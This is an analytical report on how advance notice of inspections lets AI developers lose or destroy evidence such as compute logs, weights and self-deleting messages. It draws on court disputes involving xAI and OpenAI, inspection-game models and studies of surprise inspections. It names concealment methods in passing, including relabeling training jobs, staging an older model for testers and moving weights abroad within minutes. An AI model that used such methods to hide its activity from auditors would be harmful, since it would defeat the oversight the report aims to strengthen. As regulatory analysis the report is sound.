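# Timing of Inspections and Enforcement When AI Developers Could Destroy Evidence

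## What evidence do AI audits rely on, and how can it disappear?

Companies that build advanced AI systems are subject to a growing set of rules, some from laws such as the European Union's AI Act and others from the companies' own published safety policies. To check whether a company followed a rule, someone has to examine the files, logs, messages and machines that show what the company built and what its staff knew. The company holds nearly all of this material and can delete most of it within minutes. The value of a check therefore depends heavily on when it happens and how much warning the company gets.

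Evidence of a training run can disappear before an inspection even if nobody acts dishonestly. Suppose a regulator suspects that a developer trained a large model without making the declaration required by law. The run ended on February 20, the regulator announces an inspection on March 1, and inspectors arrive on March 15. The developer's computing cluster uses Prometheus, a common open-source monitoring program, on its default setting, which keeps measurements for 15 days. On March 1, Prometheus still holds readings from the last six days of the run. By March 15, its oldest reading dates from February 28, so it holds none from the run. A developer that wanted to hide the run could have used the same two weeks to delete the model and edit the job records.

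The two weeks are the notice period, which is the time between a developer learning of an inspection and the inspectors gaining access. The 15 days are an evidence lifetime, which is how long a record survives if nobody acts to save it or delete it early. Without either intervention, a record outlasts the notice period only if its age on the day of the letter plus the notice period is less than its lifetime. An unannounced inspection has no notice period, and a short-notice inspection gives hours or a few days.

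The words "audit", "inspection", "investigation" and "enforcement" overlap in ordinary speech. An audit is a structured check of a developer against a stated standard, which the auditor and developer usually plan together. In an inspection, officials look at premises, systems or records themselves, in person or remotely. An investigation starts from suspicion of a particular breach and may draw on inspections, interviews and written demands for documents. Enforcement is what an authority does about a breach, such as fining the company or ordering it to withdraw a model.

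### The records and how long they last

The lifetimes below reflect common engineering practice and software defaults. A given developer's settings may differ widely.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Usual lifetime | Fastest deletion | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns) and checkpoints (snapshots from during training) | That a model exists, its size, what it can do, roughly when training took place | Years for finished models; days to months for intermediate checkpoints, which fill storage quickly | Minutes | Cloud host; anyone who downloaded an openly released model |
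| Training data | What the model learned from, including pirated or personal material | Months to years after training | Minutes to hours | Original sources and data vendors; rarely anyone for the final mixture |
| Code | How staff built the model and which safeguards they switched on | Years | Minutes on the main server; longer for copies on staff laptops | Code-hosting company |
| Job and compute logs | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | An hour to a few months for detail; years for bills | Minutes | Cloud provider; electricity supplier, in rough outline |
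| User conversation logs | What the model told people | Often until the user deletes the chat, then about a month | Hours, given the volume | Users and business customers |
| Agent transcripts (step-by-step records of an AI agent's work) | Which commands the agent ran, in what order, and any reasoning it wrote out | Days to months | Minutes | Owners of outside systems the agent used, for their end only |
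| Evaluation results | Which dangers the developer had measured, and when | Years for reports; weeks to months for raw outputs | Minutes | Outside testers |
| Staff messages | Who decided something, what they knew and why | Years for email; hours to weeks for self-deleting messages | Immediate | Recipients, unless the app deletes both ends |
| Hardware | The most computing the developer could have done | Several years | Minutes to wipe; days or weeks to move | Chip sellers' and landlords' records |

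Compute logs are among the shortest-lived records in the table. Kubernetes, the software many clusters use to assign work to machines, discards its event records after an hour by default. Amazon's cloud service keeps its standard history of account activity for 90 days.

These are also the most important records for an undeclared training run, because inspectors need them to estimate how much computing the run used. That amount is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the 10²⁵ threshold past which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, such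 as those behind chatbots) carries systemic risk. An inspector could still count the chips a year later, but would need logs to establish the 30 days and the 40 percent. Without those logs, the inspector could not rule out that the chips had spent the month answering customers' questions instead of training a model.

An inspector can also estimate the total number of training operations from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters, but counting the tokens requires the training data or an accurate record of its size. If the developer has lost both its compute logs and its dataset, the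 inspector has very little to calculate from, even if the model is still on disk.

Records held by outside parties help auditors most when the developer rents its computers. A cloud provider's bills will show that a customer rented 10,000 chips for a month, even if the customer deletes its own records. If a developer owns its data center, the only outside record may be electricity meter readings, which are not enough to distinguish training from ordinary use with much confidence.

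Conversation logs can show what a model did once people were using it. News organizations suing OpenAI over copyright want to know how far ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI would ordinarily have deleted many of its output logs, but in May 2025 the court ordered it to keep them, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recounts. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized chats, rejecting its proposal to search the sample itself and produce only a selection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

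### Four ways to lose a record

Routine deletion can destroy evidence without bad intent. A retention period expires, or someone deletes old checkpoints to save on storage or erases files by accident. The regulator in the opening example lost its evidence through routine deletion.

Deliberate destruction means deleting a record so that somebody else cannot use it. Spoliation is the legal term for destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence that a party had a duty to keep. It can include careless loss, but it does not include deliberate destruction of a file that a company had no duty to keep.

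Alteration leaves a record in place but makes its content false. For example, an engineer might relabel a training job as maintenance. Staging is broader and means preparing a site, system or set of records so that inspectors don't see normal operation, for instance by loading an older, less dangerous model onto the servers they plan to test.

A developer can put a record out of an inspector's reach without destroying it by moving it to another country. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second can send them abroad in under two minutes. The developer can then wipe the local copy, leaving the weights only in a country where the inspector may have no powers.

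Physical evidence is harder to destroy than digital evidence. Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloth and find uranium particles after the material has left the building. A deleted file often leaves no trace, because modern solid-state drives clear freed space in the background. Destroying a key a few dozen bytes long makes encrypted data unreadable at once, however much there is. An edited log entry can also look exactly like an original one, unless the developer gave an outsider a digital fingerprint of the log before the edit.

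Digital records can be hard to destroy because backup systems copy them and engineers download them, and an exact copy is as good evidence as the original. Someone who wants to destroy a file has to find every copy, and may not know how many there are. Self-deleting messages are easier to destroy because the app deletes the sender's and the recipient's copies together.

### Self-deleting messages at xAI

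One AI developer's use of such messages is being disputed in court. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and his social media company X Corp. sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They argue that Apple unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok, by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. In a brief of February 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of documents relevant to the case.

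OpenAI, xAI's opponent in litigation, alleges that xAI's leaders conducted business through self-deleting messages. The allegation rests mainly on one witness, xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works at OpenAI. In a sworn declaration, he states that xAI's senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, an app with self-deleting messages, and that Musk later directed staff to XChat, a similar service built by X. He also states that Musk set their own exchanges to vanish within a week, and that executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive. He does not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although the company was already in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI. He has direct knowledge of his own exchanges with Musk, but his statement that Musk chose short settings to ensure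 that nothing was preserved is his understanding of Musk's motive, given on behalf of his new employer.

xAI's known answer is thin, and it comes by way of OpenAI's brief, because the response itself is confidential. OpenAI had asked xAI in November 2025 to admit that its executives used self-deleting messages for matters relevant to the suit. xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant. On December 31 it replied that it was not currently aware of any such communications, and denied the request on that basis. OpenAI's retort was that nobody can be currently aware of messages that no longer exist. An auditor would run into the same trouble, since an empty message archive fits a company that had nothing to hide and also one that deleted everything.

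Courts in that part of the United States ask three things before they find spoliation: whether the party had a duty to keep the evidence, whether it culpably breached that duty, and whether the loss harmed the other side. If a court finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, it may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing material would have counted against the party that lost it, or even end the case. The duty begins once a party should foresee litigation. OpenAI has a fairly strong argument here, because xAI brought this suit and so must have foreseen it before anyone else did. It is less clear how long before filing xAI foresaw the suit. OpenAI would date the duty from June 10, 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk publicly attacked it, but his anger at the deal doesn't by itself show a plan to sue over it.

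OpenAI asked the court to forbid self-deleting messages for business at both companies and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public ruling on the spoliation claim and no public brief from xAI answering it. The existing rulings concern which messages xAI and X must hand over. On May 13, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in its *Order* (2026), told the two companies to finish producing XChat and text messages by June 3. It also told them to produce relevant documents from Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, on the ground that Musk controls those accounts. This second instruction bears on the removal of evidence because it covers business records held in another company's systems. X objected that Musk is not himself a plaintiff and that OpenAI should subpoena the other companies directly, according to MLex's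 *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). The district judge upheld the order in June, 9to5Mac reported.

*OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court it had received, by late May, ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages. Either deletion or slow or reluctant production would explain these numbers. At the May hearing, xAI and X had said that they were still working through the XChat and text messages. Apple has since settled. *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the case against OpenAI was still going in October.

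Two older rulings that OpenAI cites carry more weight than OpenAI's own accusations, because judges made them after hearing both sides. In 2022, in the dispute over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware court concluded that people on Musk's side had likely let relevant Signal messages be deleted automatically, and that those messages could not be recovered. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a dispute between self-driving-car companies, a California federal court imposed case-ending sanctions after a chief executive introduced a messaging app that automatically deleted messages and told staff they had better use it.

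### Deleted datasets and erased searches at OpenAI

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have spent years asking about Books1 and Books2, two training datasets that contained pirated books from Library Genesis, an unauthorized online library. In 2024 letters to the court, summarized by the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, OpenAI said it stopped training on the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 "due to their non-use". The deletion came about a year before the first copyright suits against the company. In an order quoted by Legal Reader, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang noted that, by OpenAI's own account, it has never deleted any other training dataset.

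The parties agree that the datasets are gone but dispute why OpenAI deleted them, which determines whether the deletion was housekeeping or the destruction of evidence. When the authors suing OpenAI asked for the reason, the company invoked attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with one's lawyers confidential. In November 2025 Judge Wang held that OpenAI had waived the privilege by offering "non-use" as an explanation and then changing its position. She declined to apply the exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI objects to order finding book deletion conversations aren't privileged* (2025) reports OpenAI's objection that the deletion had nothing to do with its alleged use of the books for training years earlier.

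District Judge Sidney Stein sided with OpenAI in February 2026, finding that the company had neither disclosed privileged material nor changed its position on the privilege, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). The 2022 discussions with lawyers therefore remain confidential for now. An investigator in this position would know what the company deleted and roughly when, but might never learn why. OpenAI's choice to single out these two datasets looks odd for routine housekeeping, but it is far from proof of a motive.

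In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

An earlier episode in the news case involved evidence the plaintiffs had made themselves. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which to search its training data. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) reports that the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the work since November 1. According to the plaintiffs' letter to the court, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search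 results on one of the machines on November 14. The plaintiffs said they had no reason to think anyone did it on purpose.

OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the folder structure and file names were missing, so the plaintiffs could not tell where their articles had been used in OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the court that a configuration change requested by the plaintiffs had caused the problem, and denied that any files were lost. In both accounts, the training data itself survived, and the plaintiffs could repeat their searches, though this would take time and money. They were vulnerable to this loss because their working notes were on a machine that OpenAI ran. Any inspector who searches a developer's data on the developer's computers and keeps no separate copy of the results would face the same risk.

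## How does advance notice change what an inspection can find?

An inspector can find a record only while it exists, so the chance of finding it depends on how often inspectors visit and how long the record lasts. Suppose visits come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the evidence of a violation lasts w years. If w is divided into many short slices, the chance of a visit in any one slice is λ times the slice's length, whatever happened earlier. Multiplying the chances that each slice passes without a visit gives e^(−λw), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit while the evidence exists is therefore 1 − e^(−λw).

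With four visits a year and logs kept for 30 days, the chance that inspectors arrive before a given log entry is deleted is about 28 percent. Keeping logs for 180 days raises that chance to about 86 percent. With 30-day logs, a regulator would need 24 visits a year to get the same result, because the chance depends only on the visit rate λ multiplied by the retention period w. Longer retention can therefore replace frequent visits, and storing logs usually costs much less than employing inspectors.

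Random visits sometimes bunch together, which wastes some of them. Four evenly spaced visits would catch a 30-day log about 33 percent of the time if the violation fell on a random day. But a developer that knows the dates can commit the violation the day after a visit, and the log will expire long before the next one. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports similar behavior among fish vendors, who hid illegal sales most often when monitors came frequently and on a predictable schedule.

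The formula assumes that a violation happens in a single moment and that a visiting inspector finds all the evidence that exists at the time. A training run lasts for weeks, which helps the inspector. If a run takes 30 days and each log entry lasts another 30, some evidence exists for 60 days, and the chance of a visit in that time is 48 percent. However, a visit on the second day would reveal only two days of training. An inspector may also arrive in the right week but overlook the relevant log among millions of others.

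### What notice takes away

Suppose the regulator announces each visit n days ahead. Even if the developer deletes nothing, it can delay a violation until the announced visit is over. A visit then finds a violation only if the announcement comes after the violation and the inspectors arrive before the record expires. That leaves a window of w − n days, and the chance of finding the violation becomes 1 − e^(−λ(w − n)). The table gives the results for four visits a year.

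| Evidence lifetime | No notice | 3 days' notice | 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15% | 12% | 1% |
| 30 days | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| 90 days | 63% | 61% | 57% |
| 180 days | 86% | 86% | 84% |

Two weeks' notice barely reduces the chance of seeing a record that is kept for six months, but it nearly eliminates the chance of seeing one that is kept for 15 days, the default retention period in Prometheus. A preservation order sent with the notice letter would return the chances to those in the "no notice" column, provided that the developer obeyed it.

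A developer that is willing to delete records can hide much more than these figures suggest. If the notice period is longer than the developer needs to delete the records within its reach, inspectors will find none of them, however often they visit and however long the rules require records to be kept. Inspectors can still find what the developer couldn't reach or forgot about, such as a cloud provider's bills or a checkpoint on a former employee's laptop, and perhaps signs of the deletion. Weights tend to have more copies than logs do, so one day's notice could be enough time to delete the logs but not every copy of the weights.

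Firms can also learn of an unannounced inspection in advance. Surprise inspections give them a reason to pay informants for a warning, a problem that *Anti‐Corruption Policies for Surprise Inspections* examines. A firm that has been warned can hide incriminating evidence just as if the regulator had given notice. Inspecting a data center requires specialists, and each specialist who helps prepare the inspection is another person who could leak the date.

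### When destruction pays

A developer with time to clean up still has to decide whether to do it. Let F be the penalty for the violation and p the chance that the regulator proves the violation if the evidence survives. Let r be the chance of proof if the developer destroys the evidence, q the chance that the regulator discovers the destruction, D the penalty for it, and c its cost to the developer. Keeping the evidence costs the developer pF on average, while destroying it costs rF + qD + c. Destruction therefore pays when

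(p − r)F > qD + c.

Suppose the penalty for a violation is F = 100, and destroying evidence lowers the chance of incurring it from p = 0.8 to r = 0.2. Suppose also that destroying evidence costs nothing (c = 0) and is penalized with probability q = 0.3. Destruction then reduces the expected penalty for the violation by 60 and adds an expected penalty of 0.3D, where D is the penalty for destruction. D must therefore reach 200, twice the penalty for the violation, before the developer no longer gains from destroying evidence.

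A court can lower this figure by treating discovered destruction as proof of the violation, the strongest form of adverse inference. The developer then escapes the penalty for the violation only if the ordinary proof fails (a chance of 0.8) and nobody discovers the destruction (a chance of 0.7). If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.56, so r rises from 0.2 to 0.44. Destruction now saves the developer only 36, and D need only reach 120. If the regulator could discover destruction 75 percent of the time, r would equal p, and destroying evidence would gain the developer nothing even with D at zero. Better detection of deletion can therefore substitute for a very large fine. However, an honest developer that loses records by accident may be penalized for a violation it never committed.

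The condition so far applies to a developer that knows inspectors are coming. Without notice, the developer has to decide whether to destroy the record before it knows whether anyone will inspect it. Let v be the chance of an inspection during the record's lifetime, and assume that only an inspection could expose the deletion. Destroying the record in advance then saves v × [(p − r)F − qD] on average, but the developer loses c every time. Part of c is the loss of the record's ordinary uses, such as finding out why a later training run failed.

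Suppose that D is 100, c is 10, and courts draw no adverse inference. With notice, destroying the record saves 60 − 30 = 30, which is more than its cost of 10, so the developer destroys it. Without notice, and with the earlier example's 28 percent chance of a visit, destroying it saves only 8.4 on average, so the developer keeps it. Surprise inspections can thus protect evidence even before they begin, as long as the developer has some use for that evidence. They protect messages much less, since executives rarely need old ones and an app can delete them at almost no cost.

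This assumes a single decision-maker who knows these numbers and cares only about the average outcome. But people within an AI company have different things to lose. An engineer who deletes a log may be protecting her own job, and a fine on the company may not deter her. Large penalties also deter less once a company cannot pay them. If F alone would bankrupt a start-up, the threat of D adds little.

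### Why higher fines can increase hiding

Raising F makes destruction more attractive unless D or q rises too. This complicates the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, since a violator who cares only about averages would treat a one-in-ten chance of paying 1,000 the same as a certain payment of 100. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added that offenders may spend money to avoid getting caught. Higher fines can lead them to spend more, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

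The destruction example shows how badly Becker's advice can fail. Suppose F = 100, D = 200, and the regulator inspects every violator, with notice. A violator expects to pay 80 whether it keeps the evidence or destroys it. If the regulator then raises F to 400 and inspects only a quarter of violators, a violator that keeps its evidence still expects to pay 80, but one that destroys it expects to pay 35, a quarter of (0.2 × 400 + 0.3 × 200). This change gives violators a reason to destroy evidence and cuts the expected penalty for those that do by more than half. The regulator would have to raise D to 800 to bring the expected penalty for destroying evidence back to 80.

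Cutting inspections can also reduce hiding, because hiding is less useful when fewer inspectors come. Langlais (2007), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, analyzed this opposing effect and found that the maximum fine may still be best if the effect is strong enough.

*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) models a regulator that chooses the fine, how often to inspect and whether to announce inspections, while firms choose how much to invest in hiding. In the model, the best fine is always the highest one available when inspections are unannounced, but it is sometimes lower when they are announced. This result depends on assumptions about how monitoring and hiding interact, but it suggests that a regulator able to impose very large fines has a particular reason to want surprise inspections as well. It does not show that surprise always produces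 more compliance. In *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019), which models firms competing with one another, the better kind of inspection varies with the circumstances.

Malik's argument only partly fits AI developers. Malik treats the resources spent on hiding violations as a waste to society, as when a factory builds a concealed waste pipe. Deleting a log uses almost no resources, so this objection to high fines is weaker for AI. But because deletion is so easy, it is also more tempting, which strengthens the worry about lost evidence.

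Penalties for destroying evidence have a similar problem. Legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that theories of law enforcement have largely ignored offenders' efforts to avoid detection, which are half of the practical problem. A larger penalty, D, discourages destruction, but it also gives anyone who does destroy evidence more reason to hide it, for instance by making the deletion look like routine housekeeping. If doubling D lowers q, the chance that the destruction is detected, from 0.3 to 0.15, the expected penalty stays the same and deterrence does not improve.

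Penalties can deter violations even when the evidence is destroyed. In *Evidence Tampering* (2004), Sanchirico criticizes judging a trial only by how well it uncovers past events, and treats it as one part of a system that influences everyday behavior. In the example with D = 100 and c = 10, a violator with notice destroys the evidence and expects to pay 20 for the violation, 30 for the destruction and 10 in costs, or 60 in total. The inspectors will usually fail to prove what happened, but a violation worth 50 to the developer is still deterred. A violation worth 70 is not, though it would have been if the evidence had survived, because the expected penalty would have stayed at 80.

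Firms can also keep less evidence in the first place. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. A developer with no duty to keep its logs can similarly set them to expire after a day without risking D.

### Why inspectors randomize

Game theory explains more precisely why an inspector should keep the date uncertain. Dresher (1962) wrote *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed period, or over a series of events such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. He also warned that a violator might tamper with the pool from which inspectors draw their samples, which is a form of staging.

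von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restated and extended Dresher's game. Its logic appears in a version with two months and one inspection. A successful violation is worth 1 to the developer. If inspectors come in the same month, they catch the violation and the developer loses 1. If they don't, the violation leaves no trace. The developer can see whether the inspector has already visited.

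If the inspector always comes in the same month, the developer violates in the other. Suppose instead that he comes in January with probability x and otherwise in February. If an undetected violation is worth 1 to the developer and a caught one −1, violating in January gives it 1 − 2x on average. Waiting gives it x, because the developer can violate safely in February if the inspector has already come, and otherwise obeys the rules. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives x = 1/3 and holds the developer's expected gain to 1/3.

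Over twelve months, the same reasoning gives each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of the inspection, and December a 2 in 13 chance. December gets extra weight because the developer knows that once the year's only inspection has happened, the rest of the year is safe. Visits at a constant random rate avoid this weakness, since a visit on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday any less likely, but some years will then need more inspectors than others.

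An inspector can benefit from announcing a random policy, which is very different from announcing a date. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected and 1/2 if it is detected, because the rules have still failed to prevent it. If he cannot commit in advance, the developer violates in January with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If he publicly commits to a one-third chance of a January visit, and others can verify the random draw, the developer gains nothing by violating in January. A chance slightly above one third makes complying strictly better for the developer. The developer still violates in February if the inspection has already taken place, but the inspector's expected loss falls to about 1/3.

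This is an example of inspector leadership, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) present in *Inspection Games* as a natural fit for inspection problems. The regulator can announce its odds of inspecting, whereas a developer can hardly announce how often it plans to break the law. Keeping to those odds is difficult because, if the policy works, visits find nothing, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip them. A published random draw and a protected budget would make the promise more believable.

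Several of Dresher's assumptions don't hold for AI developers. His inspector catches every violation in the month of a visit and none from earlier months, as if evidence lasted exactly one month. Real records expire at different times, and an inspector can miss things. More seriously, a developer that trains a forbidden model in one unwatched month can keep using it for years. Von Stengel's version allows some violations to be worth much more than others, such as the last theft of nuclear material needed for a bomb, but it requires the penalty for getting caught to grow in proportion to the violation's value, which a capped fine doesn't do.

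### How soon inspectors find out, and what false alarms cost

In Dresher's model, the inspector catches a violation immediately or never. In nuclear inspection, material remains missing after a violation, so the main concern is how soon inspectors notice. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models an operator that tries to maximize the time between the start of a violation and its detection.

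*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) analyzes a close variant of that model, with two unannounced inspections a year and a final stock-taking that always exposes the violation. If inspections are error-free, the inspector's best dates are one third and two thirds of the way through the year, and a violation lasts four months before detection. The operator then obeys the rules if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from four months of violation. If each inspection misses half of violations, the penalty must be at least as large as six months of gain.

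The inspector in that model can use evenly spaced dates because the operator can start a violation only at the beginning of the year or right after an inspection. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) lets the operator start at any time and gives the inspector one visit before a final, perfect inspection at the end of the year. No fixed date is then a stable strategy, because the operator can start just after it. If the operator knows the date, the inspector's best choice is the middle of the year, and the violation lasts six months. If the inspector draws the date at random from roughly the first 63 percent of the year, favoring the later part of that range, the violation lasts 37 percent of a year on average, or about 134 days. Knowing the date therefore lets the violation last about seven weeks longer on average, even though nobody in the model can destroy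 evidence.

Rothenstein and Zamir also calculated how inspection errors affect the time to detection. In their model, the operator doesn't notice the visit unless the inspector raises an alarm. A false alarm tells the operator that the only surprise visit is over, and it starts violating at once. If inspections raise false alarms 20 percent of the time but never miss a violation, the average time to detection rises from 37 to about 39 percent of the year. If they miss 20 percent of violations but raise no false alarms, the average rises to 45 percent.

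Avenhaus and Krieger likewise concluded that planners could ignore false alarms when choosing inspection dates, since they have little effect on the best dates. But false alarms also weaken deterrence in their model. An operator that obeys the rules still has to pay to clear them up, so the penalty for violations must be higher to keep obeying worthwhile. This could matter more for AI than for uranium, because training can be hard to tell from ordinary use, and a developer that repeatedly has to prove its innocence benefits less from obeying the rules.

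These models also rely on the closing inspection, and AI regulators have nothing equivalent. The nearest candidate is compute accounting, which tracks how a developer used its computing power so that undeclared training shows up as a gap. But it would depend on records that the developer could lose or alter.

A third group of models sets a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For nuclear material, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give critical times ranging from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium, based on how long it takes to turn each material into a weapon component. The lifetime of evidence sets a similar deadline, because an inspector who needs a log that is kept for 30 days must arrive before it is deleted.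 But while the time needed to make a weapon component depends largely on physics and engineering, a developer can shorten the life of its own logs, even after it learns that inspectors are coming. Models with a fixed deadline therefore probably understate the value of surprise for AI inspections.

Whether inspections should be random or predictable depends on their purpose. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle modeled someone who hires an agent for a long project and fires the agent if an inspection reveals shirking. Predictable inspections worked best when effort mainly produced breakthroughs, and random ones worked best when it mainly prevented breakdowns. AI safety rules mostly aim to prevent breakdowns, which favors random inspections.

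*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists unannounced random checks among its options for reviewing AI developers, along with periodic reviews, which are easier to plan and make findings easier to compare over time. A regulator could use periodic reviews for records that are hard to destroy, such as published safety policies, and save unannounced checks for logs and messages.

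## Do unannounced inspections find more in other fields?

The case for surprise inspections rests mostly on models so far. Regulators of medicines, hospitals, factories and weapons have tried them, with less clear-cut results. Those results are hard to interpret, partly because a surprise visit can have three separate effects. It can find violations that people would have hidden with advance warning. It can make people obey the rules all year, because inspectors might come on any day. It can also make them obey only while the inspectors are in the building, in which case the inspectors may mistake unusually good compliance for normal.

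### Finding more

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspects American drug factories without notice, but it has warned foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Bottle of Lies*, the journalist Eban (2019) reports that the FDA's India office switched to short notice or none in 2014. It planned the first visit for a Monday in January, at a factory owned by Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. Fearing a leak, the officer in charge booked flights outside the agency's travel system and moved the visit to Sunday. Two investigators found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and laboratory forms, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge.

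The date had apparently leaked. The investigators arrived during the preparations and caught the staging itself, so they may have learned more than they would have from a visit that nobody expected. At another factory, the sterility records were in perfect order, but the samples they described did not exist.

Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent under the pilot. The increase is large, but it is fairly weak evidence about the effect of surprise alone. The pilot was meant to cover every inspection in India, so it left no comparison group of Indian factories that still got long notice. It also took travel arrangements away from the companies, which had been treating investigators to golf and trips to the Taj Mahal. And it began months after Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to seven felonies, which may have made investigators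 more suspicious of everyone. The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 and later said only that it had made the decision after an evaluation.

A better test followed, but its results are hard to find. Congress ordered a new pilot in India and China in its 2022 spending bill, according to RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported that the FDA planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced visits. The follow-up notes to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) record that the Indian phase began in March 2022 and that the FDA handed over an evaluation in April 2023. The notes don't give the evaluation's findings, and neither does the FDA's May 2025 announcement extending unannounced inspections to more foreign factories.

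In that announcement, the FDA states that it finds serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms get warning. Yet GAO found similar levels of deficiencies at foreign and domestic factories, according to *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*, an article from the trade association DCAT. The two comparisons may not measure the same thing, since the FDA's announcement covers food and medical devices as well as drugs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic factories differ in many other ways.

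The best-designed study of unannounced inspections found that surprise had no effect. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals in Denmark to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. To preserve the surprise, the researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let all the hospitals assume that surveyors would arrive two days before the meeting. Surveyors visited the 12 hospitals about three months before they were expected. They rated each department they visited on up to 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly, for a total of 16,202 ratings.

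Surveyors found full compliance in 96.0 percent of ratings at the unannounced hospitals and 96.5 percent at the announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 points more failures at the unannounced hospitals to 1.3 points fewer. This rules out the five-point gap that the researchers designed the trial to detect, but not a gap of 2.5 points, which would be about 70 percent more failures than the 3.5 percent found at the announced hospitals.

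The hospitals given notice also had little reason to make themselves look good, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed beforehand that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Managers who already saw accreditation as a paperwork burden may have ignored the warning. The trial is therefore good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing depends on the outcome, but we can't infer much from it about a company facing a large fine. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organizations would fall below the accreditation threshold if surveyed at short notice than had in their previous survey.

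*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator can close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity. Under the existing system, each plant hired its own auditor and agreed on the dates of visits. To check these audits, the researchers sent independent engineers, unannounced, to a sample of the plants to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit for particulates, while the engineers found 59 percent over it.

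Most of that gap probably came from auditors making up numbers, rather than from surprise. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Plants that cleaned up for expected visits might account for some of this bunching. However, the engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and staging can't explain that, since no plant would want to look dirtier than it was. Plants were also paying about 24,000 rupees for audits that would have cost around 40,000 to carry out properly, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements. The false reports came to light because an independent team made surprise visits, and the original auditors might not have exposed them even if they had also come unannounced.

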